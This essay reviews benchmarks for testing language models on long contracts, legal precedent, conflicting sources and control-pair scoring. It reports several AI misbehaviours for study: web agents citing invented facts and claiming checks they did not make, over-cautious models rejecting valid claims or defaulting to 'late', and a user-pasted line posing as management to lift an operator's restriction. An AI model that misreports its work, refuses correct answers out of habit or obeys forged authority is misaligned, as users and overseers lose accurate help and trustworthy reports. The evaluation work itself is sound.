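Sourati and colleagues also looked at why models did worse with the search tool. They split questions about multi-page documents into cases where the tool had found every right page and cases where it had missed at least one. When the tool found them all, the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than when they were given just the right pages. When it missed at least one, they scored 35 to 39 points lower, so most of these models' difficulty with the tool came from failing to find the right pages.

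The two Gemini models had a different weakness. Even with every necessary page present and at most two unnecessary ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. A tester who checked only the citations would have missed those errors.

Models sometimes fail on the right pages because they misread them, not because they judge badly. Tables in financial reports were the hardest material, with an average accuracy of 28.9% even on the right pages. When the team added typed copies of the tables, GPT-5.4's score on these questions rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. The model had mostly been misreading the images. A contract test should therefore supply the file as clean text, unless it is also meant to test reading scanned pages.

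### Facts that lie in two places

Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted four contradictions in each of four documents. Each contradiction is between two distant sections, neither of which is wrong by itself. In a software agreement, for instance, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another gives a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination. The models had to review each document, which resembles the contract case because a reviewer doesn't know in advance which clauses to compare.

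Ten model set-ups each produced 40 reviews, so each set-up had 160 chances to report a contradiction. Nine of them missed between 20.6% and 38.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B missed 95.6%. The Anthropic models showed no sign of progress. Sonnet 4.5 missed 20.6%, and the later Opus 4.7 missed 22.5% without extended reasoning and 23.1% with it. Such small differences mean little, though, because there were only sixteen different contradictions.

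Fukui then split each document's sections among five copies of the model and combined their reviews into one report. The miss rates rose to between 73.8% and 100%. Some rise was inevitable, since a copy given only the arbitration clause has no information about the Tokyo court. This is a practical danger because many AI products now divide work this way without telling the user, and the combined report reads as if one reviewer had seen everything.

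Fukui discloses that the experiment's instructions assigned sections by labels that didn't match the documents. In a corrected rerun with Opus 4.7 on two of the documents, one reader found 70 of 80 contradictions and the divided readers found 12, so the mismatched labels don't explain the drop. All the miss rates may also be too high, because the automatic grader received only the first 8,000 characters of each report and would have counted any contradiction mentioned only after that point as missed.

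Fukui also tested versions of the documents without the contradictions. Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning had the lowest miss rate when several copies divided the work, but it also reported a nonexistent contradiction in 6 of 24 reviews of these clean versions, compared with 1 of 24 for Sonnet 4.5. Some of its advantage therefore came from reporting problems more readily. The false-alarm figures are for divided reviews, so they don't show how often a single reader makes the same mistake.

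In one divided review, the copies wrote in their private notes that the agreement looked mutual but consistently favoured one side. The final report mentioned none of the four contradictions. Fukui's reading, that the model saw the defects and didn't care about them, is too strong, because noticing that a contract is one-sided is different from noticing that two of its clauses can't both apply.

Distance between the relevant pages seems to matter in ordinary document questions too. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,124 questions about 273 documents averaging 51 pages. Accuracy fell clearly when the supporting pages were further apart and when they formed more separate clusters. The number of supporting pages predicted accuracy less well. Questions that draw on distant pages may also be harder for other reasons, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of distance.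 A writer can isolate it in the contract file by moving the amendment from page 104 to page 13 and changing nothing else.

A question may appear to need several passages when one is enough. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a set of 1,519 questions about professional documents with a median length of 211 pages, used a check for this. If *U* is the set of sections that a question *q* should depend on, a draft passes only if

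for every section *u* in *U*, *q* is not answerable from *U* without *u*.

In the contract file, the check works for clause 14.2, because you can't tell from the amendment alone what the ninety days are for. It fails for the amendment, because the question can still be answered without page 104, and the answer is yes. For an item with a misleading obvious answer, the writer should instead check that removing the decisive fact changes the correct answer.

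The XL-DocBench team also gave each draft question to a model without any document and rejected the question if the model could guess the answer. This filter removed more drafts than any other. Of 3,550 drafts, 2,104 passed review by human experts, and the team then dropped 585 of those, mainly because they were too easy.

The best system, GPT-5.4 with a page-search program called SimpleDoc, scored 44.0%. The score is low partly because easy questions were removed. If the system had answered all 585 of those correctly, it would have scored about 60% on the full set of 2,104. Some models also never received the whole file. DeepSeek-V3.2 could take in about 102,000 tokens (pieces of text), while the average document had about 227,000, so its failures on long documents may come from pages it never received. Before testing the 200-page contract file, the tester should confirm that page 104 actually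 reaches the model.

For 218 of the questions, the correct response is that the documents don't contain the answer. Search made this harder to recognise. On these questions, GPT-5.4 scored 70.6% when it received the documents as text, but 22.0% when it used MDocAgent, another page-search program. XL-DocBench attributes the drop to partly relevant pages, which encourage a model to answer. The 60-day clause could have the same effect in the contract case, since a search for "31 December" would return it but not the amendment.

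### Correct answers without the evidence

A model can also answer the contract question correctly without finding the amendment, either by miscounting the days or by defaulting to a cautious answer. To check whether the model found the decisive fact, a tester also has to ask for the evidence behind its answer.

Feng and colleagues required models to give the supporting pages, the exact areas on those pages, the facts they took from them and the answer. Only 29.06% of GPT-5.4's correct answers came with a complete chain of evidence, the highest rate of any model. Another 51.92% had a partly reliable chain, and 19.02% had a completely unreliable one.

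A model can read the right sentence and still fail the standard, because a complete chain also requires it to mark the right area of the page precisely. This was the weakest skill in every system, so GPT-5.4 did not necessarily guess 71% of its correct answers. For the contract case, it would be fairer to require only the page number and the changed notice period.

Feng and colleagues gave four models progressively more help, starting with the right pages, then the right areas, and finally the relevant facts written out. The pages raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4.1 points and that of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B by 11.6. The facts produced the largest gain for all four models and brought Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92.0%. Feng and colleagues conclude that extracting facts is the main bottleneck. However, a model given the relevant facts also doesn't have to judge which facts matter.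 In the contract case, a model given the sentence "the notice period is now ninety days" would have little left to work out.

### Agents that have to look for the fact

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as opening pages, before it answers. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) built 750 tasks called MIRAGE in which the first page often points to the wrong decision and the decisive evidence is on other pages. A refund request may look fraudulent until the agent checks the customer's order history. They tested eight models on 115 of the tasks, which involved Wikipedia edits, an online shop and moderation of a Reddit-style forum.

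Each Wikipedia task had three or four required pages, one of which opened automatically. Most agents opened about 30% of the required pages, so they hardly went beyond that first one. They still scored between 41.1% and 62.3% on their decisions, partly because there were only four options and some wrong choices received 80% credit.

On forum tasks that depended on a user's history, the average score was 70.8% for the decision and 5.0% for the reasoning. Like the results on evidence chains, this gap shows that a correct decision can be weak evidence of a sound investigation.

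Sakib and colleagues then gave the agents hints about where to look, such as checking a user's actual comments. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Tasks | Required pages opened | Decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +16.0 | +11.4 |
| Forum | +9.0 | +7.9 |
| Wikipedia | +3.2 | 0 |

In the shop and the forum, much of the problem was that agents didn't look. For the Wikipedia result, Sakib and colleagues suggest instead that the agents found evidence against their first impression but couldn't overturn it. Support for this is weak, because the hints led the agents to open so few extra pages that most agents probably never saw that evidence, and there were only 35 Wikipedia tasks. A better test would be to show agents the contradicting evidence directly and see whether they change their decisions.

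The agents' accounts of their own work were also unreliable. They cited invented facts in 12.6% of 2,424 runs. If the contract file were a folder of separate documents, the tester should record which ones the agent opened, because an agent's claim to have checked for amendments doesn't prove that it did.

### Facts in a layperson's story

The contract file is long but orderly. Each document has a date and a purpose, and the amendment names the clause it changes. Lou and Shin argue that legal tests give models even more help, because experts have already selected the relevant facts, arranged them and framed the legal question. Much of a lawyer's skill lies in that preparation, so high scores show how useful a model might be to a lawyer but don't measure how well it would serve someone without one.

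About three quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. In a survey that Lou and Shin cite, federal judges and court clerks reported that people without lawyers often leave out important facts or bury them in a hard-to-follow narrative. In the contract case, the buyer might write two pages about late deliveries and a rude account manager, and mention halfway through that "when they moved us to the Leeds warehouse in March we all signed something and it went up to ninety days".

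To illustrate the argument, Lou and Shin altered 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a test based on law school examinations. They added typing errors to as many as every second word. In other versions, they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after the question, or inserted two such sentences between each of its parts. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the three models changed.

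The experiment is too small to establish much, as Lou and Shin acknowledge. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so the changes in ranking could be due to chance. All three models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. More importantly, scenery is a poor imitation of a client's story because it is easy to recognise as irrelevant and leaves the legal facts in an expert's words. Lou and Shin expect relevant-sounding clutter to do more harm, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

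They also warn that the gap between tidy and messy questions may widen as models improve, because developers train and select models on tidy ones. The VELD-QA results suggest the opposite for unnecessary pages, which hurt the strongest models least. Those pages came from professional documents, though, so it remains unclear whether the gap would widen for rambling stories.

Leaving a fact out is a different problem from burying it. In a small study reported in *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about real civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%, although their messages were similar in length. If the buyer never mentions the paper they signed in March, careful reading won't reveal the 90-day period, so the answer key should give credit to a reply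 that asks about amendments.

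## Putting authorities in conflict

A file can contain every fact the model needs and still suggest two answers, because two of its documents conflict. How the model should respond depends on what can resolve the conflict.

A rule of precedence often settles a conflict between authorities. A higher source overrides a lower one, as a statute overrides a regulation. Later sources override earlier ones, and specific provisions override general ones. If neither source outranks the other, the quality of the evidence may settle the conflict. If nothing in the materials settles it, the model should report the disagreement and say what would resolve it.

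The contract case can produce all of these conflicts. For the last two rows of this table, suppose the buyer sent the notice at the end of September, so that its arrival date matters.

| What settles it | The conflict | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A rule of precedence | The signed amendment gives 90 days, and an account manager's e-mail gives 60 | 90 days |
| The quality of the evidence | A courier's scan shows delivery on 1 October, and the seller's receptionist thinks it was "the week after" | The notice very probably arrived on 1 October, a day before the deadline |
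| Nothing in the file | The buyer's driver remembers 1 October, the receptionist remembers 5 October, and neither kept a record | The file doesn't show whether the notice arrived in time |

A good response to one of these conflicts can be a bad response to another. Averaging makes sense for two rough estimates, but not for notice periods of 60 and 90 days, because no document gives a period of 75 days. Reporting the disagreement is right for the driver and the receptionist, but for the amendment and the e-mail, the model should give the answer that the file contains. The writer should therefore mix the three kinds in a test, so that a model can't do well by always hedging.

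### When a rule of precedence decides

For the e-mail version, the contract also needs a clause saying that changes take effect only if both companies sign them. The March amendment meets that condition. On 14 October the seller's account manager writes to the buyer, "Don't worry, it's still sixty days." The buyer gives notice on 20 October and asks whether it is in time. The notice is late, because an unsigned e-mail can't change the notice period.

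The e-mail makes a strong surface answer. It is the newest document on the subject, it comes from the seller's own side, and it tells the buyer what the buyer hopes to hear. It also misleads a model that applies "later beats earlier" mechanically. That rule compares documents of equal standing, and the signature clause denies the e-mail that standing. (A court might still hold the seller to its manager's assurance, an objection that the answer key has to meet.)

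The writer can then change one detail at a time. If the chief executive sends the e-mail instead of the account manager, the obvious answer becomes more tempting, but the right answer stays the same. If a second signed amendment restores the 60 days, "in time" becomes correct. Deleting the signature clause is riskier because companies can often change a contract informally unless the contract forbids it, so the right answer would be open to legal argument.

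Instructions can conflict just as documents can. A company that deploys a model, usually called the operator, gives it standing instructions, and a user may ask for something they forbid. Developers generally train models to put the operator's instructions above the user's, within limits that the developer sets. Suppose the seller runs an assistant on its website and tells it not to advise on ending contracts. If the buyer asks about the deadline, the assistant should decline and say that the buyer needs to ask elsewhere. If the buyer pastes in a line that claims to come from the seller's management and lifts the restriction, the assistant should still treat it as coming from a user. But the seller might instead tell the assistant to say that the notice period is 120 days. The seller's rank doesn't settle that case, because an operator can decide what the assistant talks about but can't change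 what the contract says. A test should score these cases separately, since a model may rank instructions correctly and still accept a false statement from the operator.

### Rules with no authority behind them

The signature clause tells the model how to rank the documents, but in FakeContext-bench the model has to infer that a rule has no authority. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark's 3,500 items from 700 false theories in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. Each item presents a theory and worked examples that follow it, then ends with a question about the real world.

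In one item, the user presents their own system of mechanics, in which the net force on a moving object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time. Three examples apply the formula consistently. The user then asks for the "actual average net force" on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The user's formula gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. Ordinary physics uses the change in velocity, so the right answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons. The only clues that the theory is false are that the user invented it and that the question is about a real object.

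The main score, the Reality Rate, leaves out replies that match neither answer:

Reality Rate = *N*(real) / (*N*(real) + *N*(context)),

where *N*(real) counts the replies that give the true answer and *N*(context) counts those that follow the false rule. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of six recent models, at 55.08%, and Kimi K3 came next with 44.78%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest, at 13.56%.

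The worked examples lowered the Reality Rate more than the statement of the theory did. In tests on Qwen3 base models, which have had no training as assistants, removing the examples raised the rate by an average of 29.8 points, removing only the statement raised it by 7.5, and removing both raised it by 43.8. The Qwen3 models with published scores started between 24% and 28%, so their rate would have been only about 70% even without the false rule. Some of the errors in these small models therefore come from weak knowledge of the subject.

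Following the examples may also not always be a mistake. Someone who sets out a private theory, works through three cases and then leaves a blank after "Answer:" may well want a fourth case worked the same way. The word "actual" is only a slight clue against that reading. A model with a low Reality Rate gives a consistent pattern more weight than such clues, but it doesn't necessarily believe the theory.

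The writer can set the same trap in the contract file, without any false physics, by adding three old letters in which the account manager uses 60 days to work out the deadlines for other years. The letters predate the amendment and were correct at the time, but a model that copies their method will get this year's deadline wrong.

### Law that has changed

A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts follow, but a court can overrule its own precedent by declaring that they should stop. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later decision (median length 17,607 words) and asked them to name every case it overruled, confirm that it had overruled a particular case, and answer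 the reversed question of whether the earlier case had overruled the later one.

| Model | Name the overruled cases | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.31% | 42.37% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.19% | 75.42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.47% | 6.36% | 62.71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.12% | 1.27% | 97.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.85% | 11.86% | 91.95% |

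One of the three failures that Zhang, Savelka and Ashley describe is that models did worse on older cases. GPT-5 named the overruled case correctly in 82.47% of the pairs since 1954, but in only 35.29% of those before 1882. The early group has just 17 pairs, of which GPT-5 got six right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11. This suggests that old legal language is a bigger obstacle for some models than for others.

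The team calls another failure shallow reasoning. Models easily rejected the reversed claim, which needs only a comparison of dates, but often failed to confirm the true one. A tendency to answer "false" could explain this more simply, since it would hurt a model on the confirming question, where the right answer was always "true", and help it on the reversed one, where the right answer was always "false". GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" to 55 of the 236 true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro more often answered "unknown", which it did 131 times. Adding later cases that cite an earlier one without overruling it would show whether a model can tell citing from overruling.

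Finally, models sometimes gave impossible answers to the open question. When asked what a 1914 decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a 1925 case that the decision doesn't mention. When directly shown claims that a decision had overruled a later case, it rejected most of them, so it could apply the rule about dates but didn't do so in its open answer.

These models date from 2025, and the scores near zero are hard to take at face value, because a model that can read a long opinion at all should find an explicit overruling more than 2% of the time. The answer format or how the text was given to the model may partly explain the low scores.

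Most precedents are never clearly overruled, but a later court may criticise a decision or "distinguish" it by finding that it doesn't fit the new facts. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested four models on 239 citations in which a later case discusses an earlier one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad categories, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest with a finer set of labels, at 67.7%.

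Those scores are less impressive than they look, because "limited or distinguished" is an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 citations, and a program that always gave it would score about 65%. On the finer labels, always answering "distinguished" would score about 55%. The more useful measure is how many precedents that are no longer good law a model finds, since that category matters most to a lawyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 21 of the 30.

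*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) contains 6,294 short claims about Supreme Court rulings, which language models wrote to resemble what a member of the public might say. The case law supports some claims, refutes others, and supported the rest until the Court overruled the decisions behind them. GPT-4o labelled 60.0% of the 500 test claims correctly from memory and 57.4% with web search. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56%.

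Putta and colleagues conclude that unrestricted search made the model worse because it returned irrelevant cases. A gap of 2.6 points on 500 claims is too small to establish that. The test also provides little evidence about outdated law in particular, since only 43 of the 500 claims rest on overruled decisions. Those claims were also the hardest to write. Human checkers accepted 74% of the ones they reviewed, compared with about 90% of the others.

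All three of these tests reward a model for noticing that newer law has replaced older law. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a test of Korean law, also includes cases in which the older law still governs, for instance because the act took place before the change. It has 100 such questions. Each describes a judgment and a later change in the law, and the model picks the combination of act and trial dates that would lead to the same outcome. With four options, guessing scores 25%.

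| Model and reasoning effort | Older law governs | Newer law governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, low | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5, high | 49.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62.0% |

GPT-5 at minimal effort scored 5.3%, far below chance, so it was systematically choosing wrong answers rather than guessing, probably because it always applied the newest law. A little more reasoning removed much of the error, but even at high effort GPT-5 got only about half of these questions right. In a matching contract item, the buyer would give notice in February, a month before the amendment, when the 60-day period still applied.

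Jung and colleagues also wrote 279 questions on whether the statutes supplied are enough to answer a client's question. GPT-5 scored about 75% overall. When some of the necessary statutes were missing, its accuracy fell from 71.7% at minimal reasoning effort to 65.1% at low effort, perhaps because it used the extra reasoning to fill the gap from memory. The questions come from only 22 consultations, so small differences in score mean little. The last set has 100 questions on why courts began to decide an issue differently, for instance because the legislature changed the statute or social conditions had changed. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.7% at low effort and GPT-5 scored 54.7%. Two versions of Qwen3-30B scored 25% and 27%, no better than guessing.

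### When the evidence has to decide

When colleagues give different estimates of the same number, there may be no formal rule for whose estimate takes precedence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) puts models in a workplace message thread where a senior figure, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party disagree, and the model has to give a single estimate. One thread is about the percentage of customers a start-up keeps, another about the return on an advertising campaign, and another about the spread of a disease.

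To measure how far the analyst sways the model, they use a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus).

The focal value is the analyst's number, and the consensus is the average of the other sources' numbers. The index is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's number. In one run, the analyst put customer retention at 49% while the others gave 85%, 82% and 80%, an average of 82.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52% to 55%. At 55%, the index is (55 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) = −27.3 / −33.3, or 0.82. Weighting all four sources equally would give an estimate of 74% and an index of 0.25.

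Describing the analyst's method changed the index most. When the other three all contradicted the analyst, adding a plausible method with valid statistics to the analyst's bare claim raised the index by an average of 0.445 across six models. The rise ranged from 0.236 for Qwen 32B to 0.671 for OLMo 3.1 Think. Technical jargon from an unsuitable method had little effect.

Impossible statistics swayed the models nearly as much as valid ones. In the retention thread, the analyst claims a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 accounts, but a sample of that size gives a margin of about two points. Replacing valid statistics with impossible ones lowered the average index across the three threads only from 0.68 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 0.58 to 0.48 for GPT-5.4. In the run above, Sonnet called the interval "suspicious" but still gave the analyst most of the weight.

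Pradhan and Goley argue that models can spot the fabrication but don't use that ability when they combine sources. When asked to review the retention claim by itself, each of the six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. The advertising thread is weaker evidence, because the models mostly lacked the knowledge to object. None found the flaw there more than 23% of the time, even in isolation.

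The retention results are also kinder to the strongest models than the paper's summary suggests. Pradhan and Goley say that a rational reader should give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics at all. By another of their measures, the analyst's share of all the influence on the estimate, three models met that standard in the retention thread:

| Model | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
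|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |

Where the flaw was visible from the numbers alone, these three models withheld the extra credit. One could argue that they should have discounted the analyst further, since someone who reports an impossible interval may have got the rest wrong too. The clearest failure is in the disease thread, where four of the six models recognised the implausible correlation in isolation at least 84% of the time, yet gave the analyst at least as much influence with it as with a realistic one.

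Disclosing a conflict of interest moved the index by only 0.018. Some of the disclosures are hard to recognise as such, so this result doesn't show that models ignore conflicts of interest. In one version of the disease thread, the analyst's disclosure is that the same model had predicted the spring surge two weeks early, which sounds like a recommendation. A test of this factor should state the interest plainly, for example that the analyst will earn a bonus if the deal goes through.

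### Track records and repeated reports

A source's past accuracy is a more direct reason to trust it than the way it writes. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, built 500 scenarios to test whether models use such reasons. In one part, two sources make opposite claims, A and B. Later checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's. The team then swaps the two records and measures how much the model's choice changes:

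Δ = *P*(chooses B when B's source has the better record) − *P*(chooses B when A's source has it).

They separately ask which source has the better record. The table below shows how six of the 13 models did on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column gives the change in choices, in percentage points, when reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independence (points) |
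|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the source with the better record, but this made no difference to its choice. A tester who asked only which source had the better record would have rated it equal to GPT-6 Sol.

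Zhang, Jiang and Lu don't call either model right, and they warn that relying more on a cue need not lead to better decisions. But for this choice, a calculation favours GPT-6 Sol. If the records reflect each source's chance of being right, the odds favour the better source by (7/8 × 1/2) to (1/8 × 1/2), or seven to one. Unless something else separates the sources, a model that must pick one should always pick the one with the better record.

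The independence results concern counting the same evidence twice, a mistake people make too. If the account manager and the warehouse manager both say the notice came on 5 October, their statements are two pieces of evidence only if the warehouse manager didn't hear it from the account manager. Qwen3.5-27B made this distinction fairly well in a separate comparison. Adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed its choices by 5.7 points, and giving that speaker a separate observation changed them by a further 58.7. In the same comparison, separate observations changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points, although independence hardly affected them in the table above. The effect of independence on a model's choices therefore depends on what else is in the scenario, and a single number can't describe it.

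Changing the order of the reports, which should not matter, also shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, compared with 0.2 for GPT-6 Sol. If the account manager's e-mail always comes after the amendment, the test writer can't tell whether a model follows it because of who sent it or because it came last, so each item should run in both orders.

### Whether deferring to a senior source is a mistake

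The right amount of deference depends on how good the other evidence is. Test writers often treat deference as a fault, as in the contract item, where an e-mail from the chief executive conflicts with a signed amendment. But in the workplace threads, deferring to the senior figure can be sound practice.

Suppose that the four estimates of customer retention are independent, unbiased and differ only in precision. The best way to combine them is to weight each by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If the other three sources are equally precise, the Source Preference Index is then simply the analyst's weight:

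*w* = (1/σ²(analyst)) / (1/σ²(analyst) + 3/σ²(others)).

If everyone's typical error is 10 points, *w* is 0.25, and the model should stay close to the other three. If the analyst shows a method with a typical error of 1.5 points, *w* rises to about 0.94. Good judgement would therefore produce a large jump in the index when the analyst describes a sound method, and Pradhan and Goley agree that giving weight to a valid method is reasonable. Likewise, a model that sides with the senior partner against an analyst's bare claim makes no error. That choice is harder to justify if the bank and the customer only repeated the partner's figure, because all three then count as one source and the analyst deserves half the weight.

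The study found almost no effect of seniority. Presenting the senior figure as a partner on the way to an investment committee, instead of as a colleague, moved the index by at most 0.013 in any model. But the index measures the analyst's influence. When the other three sources agree closely, as they did when the analyst was the only one to disagree, a model could give more weight to the partner and less to the bank, and the index would hardly change. A direct test of deference needs the partner to disagree with everyone else, and only the partner's title should change between versions.

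An answer key should therefore count deference as an error only when the item contains better evidence than the senior person's word. If the buyer has only the account manager's e-mail, a good reply accepts 60 days provisionally and advises checking the contract for amendments. If the file also contains the signed amendment, the reply should follow the amendment regardless of the manager's rank.

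### When nothing settles the conflict

The driver and the receptionist remember different days, and no document supports either of them. A model that picks a date is overconfident even if the date turns out to be right. Measuring this takes a score that rewards acknowledging the conflict, and Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose one. A language model splits a reply into separate claims and labels each source document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Two measures follow, and lower is better for both:

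- CS-C is the proportion of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
- CS-R is the average, over the claims, of *D*⁻ / (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻), where *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ are the numbers of supporting and contradicting documents.

If the reply is "The notice arrived on 1 October", the driver's statement supports it and the receptionist's contradicts it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 0.5. If the reply is "The driver remembers 1 October and the receptionist 5 October", each statement supports part of it. Partial support counts as support, so both scores are 0.

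Liu and colleagues tested their labelling method on ConflictBench, a collection of 2,293 items from existing datasets. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method correctly detected whether a claim had conflicting evidence 93.5% of the time. They then gave three models sets of web pages that disagreed on a topic and asked for a three-paragraph report, 100 times each. About half of the claims took a side on a disputed point (CS-C was 0.51 for GPT-5.4-Mini, 0.53 for GPT-5.4-Nano and 0.54 for Qwen3-32B). Asking the models to hedge and to acknowledge conflicts lowered these scores by less than 0.02.

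The way the method splits sentences may be part of the problem. If it turns the balanced reply above into two claims, one for each date, each claim has one document supporting it and another contradicting it, and the reply scores as badly as one that picks a single date. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why their most detailed instructions, which required every view to be attributed to its source, sometimes did no better than a brief request to hedge. CS-C also counts a claim that every document contradicts as free of conflict, because no document supports it, so a tester needs CS-R or a separate check to catch invented facts.

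The larger limitation is that the method treats all documents as equally reliable, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. On the item with the account manager's e-mail, the amendment supports the correct reply, "The notice period is 90 days", but the e-mail contradicts it, so the reply scores as poorly as "60 days". The same problem appeared when the team told models about the conflicts it had found and let them answer again. This usually helped, but one model that had correctly said Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it, changed its answer because several documents contradicted it. A score for acknowledging conflict should be used only for items like the driver and the receptionist, where the writer has checked that neither rank nor evidence can settle the conflict.

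## Pairing each question with a control version

A model can get the contract case right by noticing the amendment or by calling every notice late out of caution. Li and colleagues test for this kind of difference by changing the errand in the car-wash question. Someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need a car there. A model that reasoned about the car will now recommend walking, but one that treats driving as the safe answer will still recommend driving.

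Excess caution also shows up in more abstract questions. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested models on 454 short cases about cause and effect and scored the valid and invalid claims separately. On the simplest kind of claim, that two things are associated, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid ones. If it also rejected every invalid one, it would score 94% on a test with nine invalid claims for every valid one, and the overall score would not show that it got most of the valid claims wrong.

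### A control for the contract case

A control version should make the surface answer right while changing as little as possible. Here is the contract case in a short form:

> Our supply contract lets us cancel from 31 December with 60 days' notice. We gave notice on 20 October. In March both companies signed an amendment raising the notice period in the supply contract to 90 days. Was our notice in time?

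For the control, the writer changes "supply" to "storage" in the third sentence. The 90-day period now applies to a different contract, so the 60-day period still applies to this one and a notice given 72 days ahead is in time.

Deleting the amendment would also make the notice timely, but a model could then pass both that version and the original by answering "late" whenever it sees a signed amendment with a longer period. The storage version catches that shortcut. The version without an amendment is still useful as a second control for telling two errors apart. A model that calls the notice late even there is cautious about deadlines in general. A model that fails only the storage version is reacting to the amendment without checking which contract it changes.

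The tester should send each version in a separate conversation, since a model that saw both would notice the changed word.

### Scoring the pair

Call "late" the constraint-respecting answer, like driving at the car wash. Li and colleagues use two rates:

- *p*_A is how often the model gives that answer when the constraint is present (A for "active").
- *p*_R is how often it gives the same answer when the constraint has been removed.

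A test without controls reports only *p*_A. Selectivity is the difference between the two rates:

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R.

It is 1 for a model that always answers "late" to the item and never to the control, and 0 for any model that ignores the amendment. A model that got both versions backwards would score −1, though this almost never happens. To put selectivity on the same scale as accuracy, they average the accuracy on the two versions:

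balanced accuracy = ½(*p*_A + (1 − *p*_R)) = (1 + *S*)/2.

There are two ways to go wrong. Over-activation, applying a constraint that isn't there, happens at the rate *p*_R. Under-activation, missing one that is there, happens at the rate 1 − *p*_A. Subtracting balanced accuracy from plain accuracy shows how far a test without controls is off:

*p*_A − (1 + *p*_A − *p*_R)/2 = ½(*p*_A + *p*_R − 1) = ½(*p*_R − (1 − *p*_A)) = ½(over-activation − under-activation).

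A model that always answers "late" has both rates equal to 1, so its plain accuracy is 100%, its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%. The formula gives the same gap between the two accuracies, ½(1 − 0) = 0.5.

GPT-5.4 is a less extreme case, with *p*_A = 0.92 and *p*_R = 0.31 on CORE-100. Its selectivity is 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is 0.805, so plain accuracy overstates its performance by ½(0.31 − 0.08), or about 11 points.

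A test without controls can also score a model too low. A model that misses 30% of the constraints and never invents one has a plain accuracy of 70% and a balanced accuracy of 85%. Whether the test scores models too high or too low therefore depends on whether they miss constraints or invent them more often, and that has to be measured.

### CORE-100

The team's earlier benchmark, HOB, included 141 prompts with the constraint removed. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these than on the originals, possibly because they were cautious by habit. But the rewrites also changed too many other things. The two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only four of 100 audited pairs were minimal pairs.

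In CORE-100, the two versions of a scenario never differ in length by more than two words. Li and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios with four versions each:

| Version | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None; the constraint is unstated | The user has a couch |
| Removed | One edit takes the constraint away | The couch becomes a lamp |
| Explicit | An added clause states the constraint | "the couch is far too heavy to carry" |
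| Salience control | An added clause of similar length is irrelevant | "the couch has a light gray fabric cover" |

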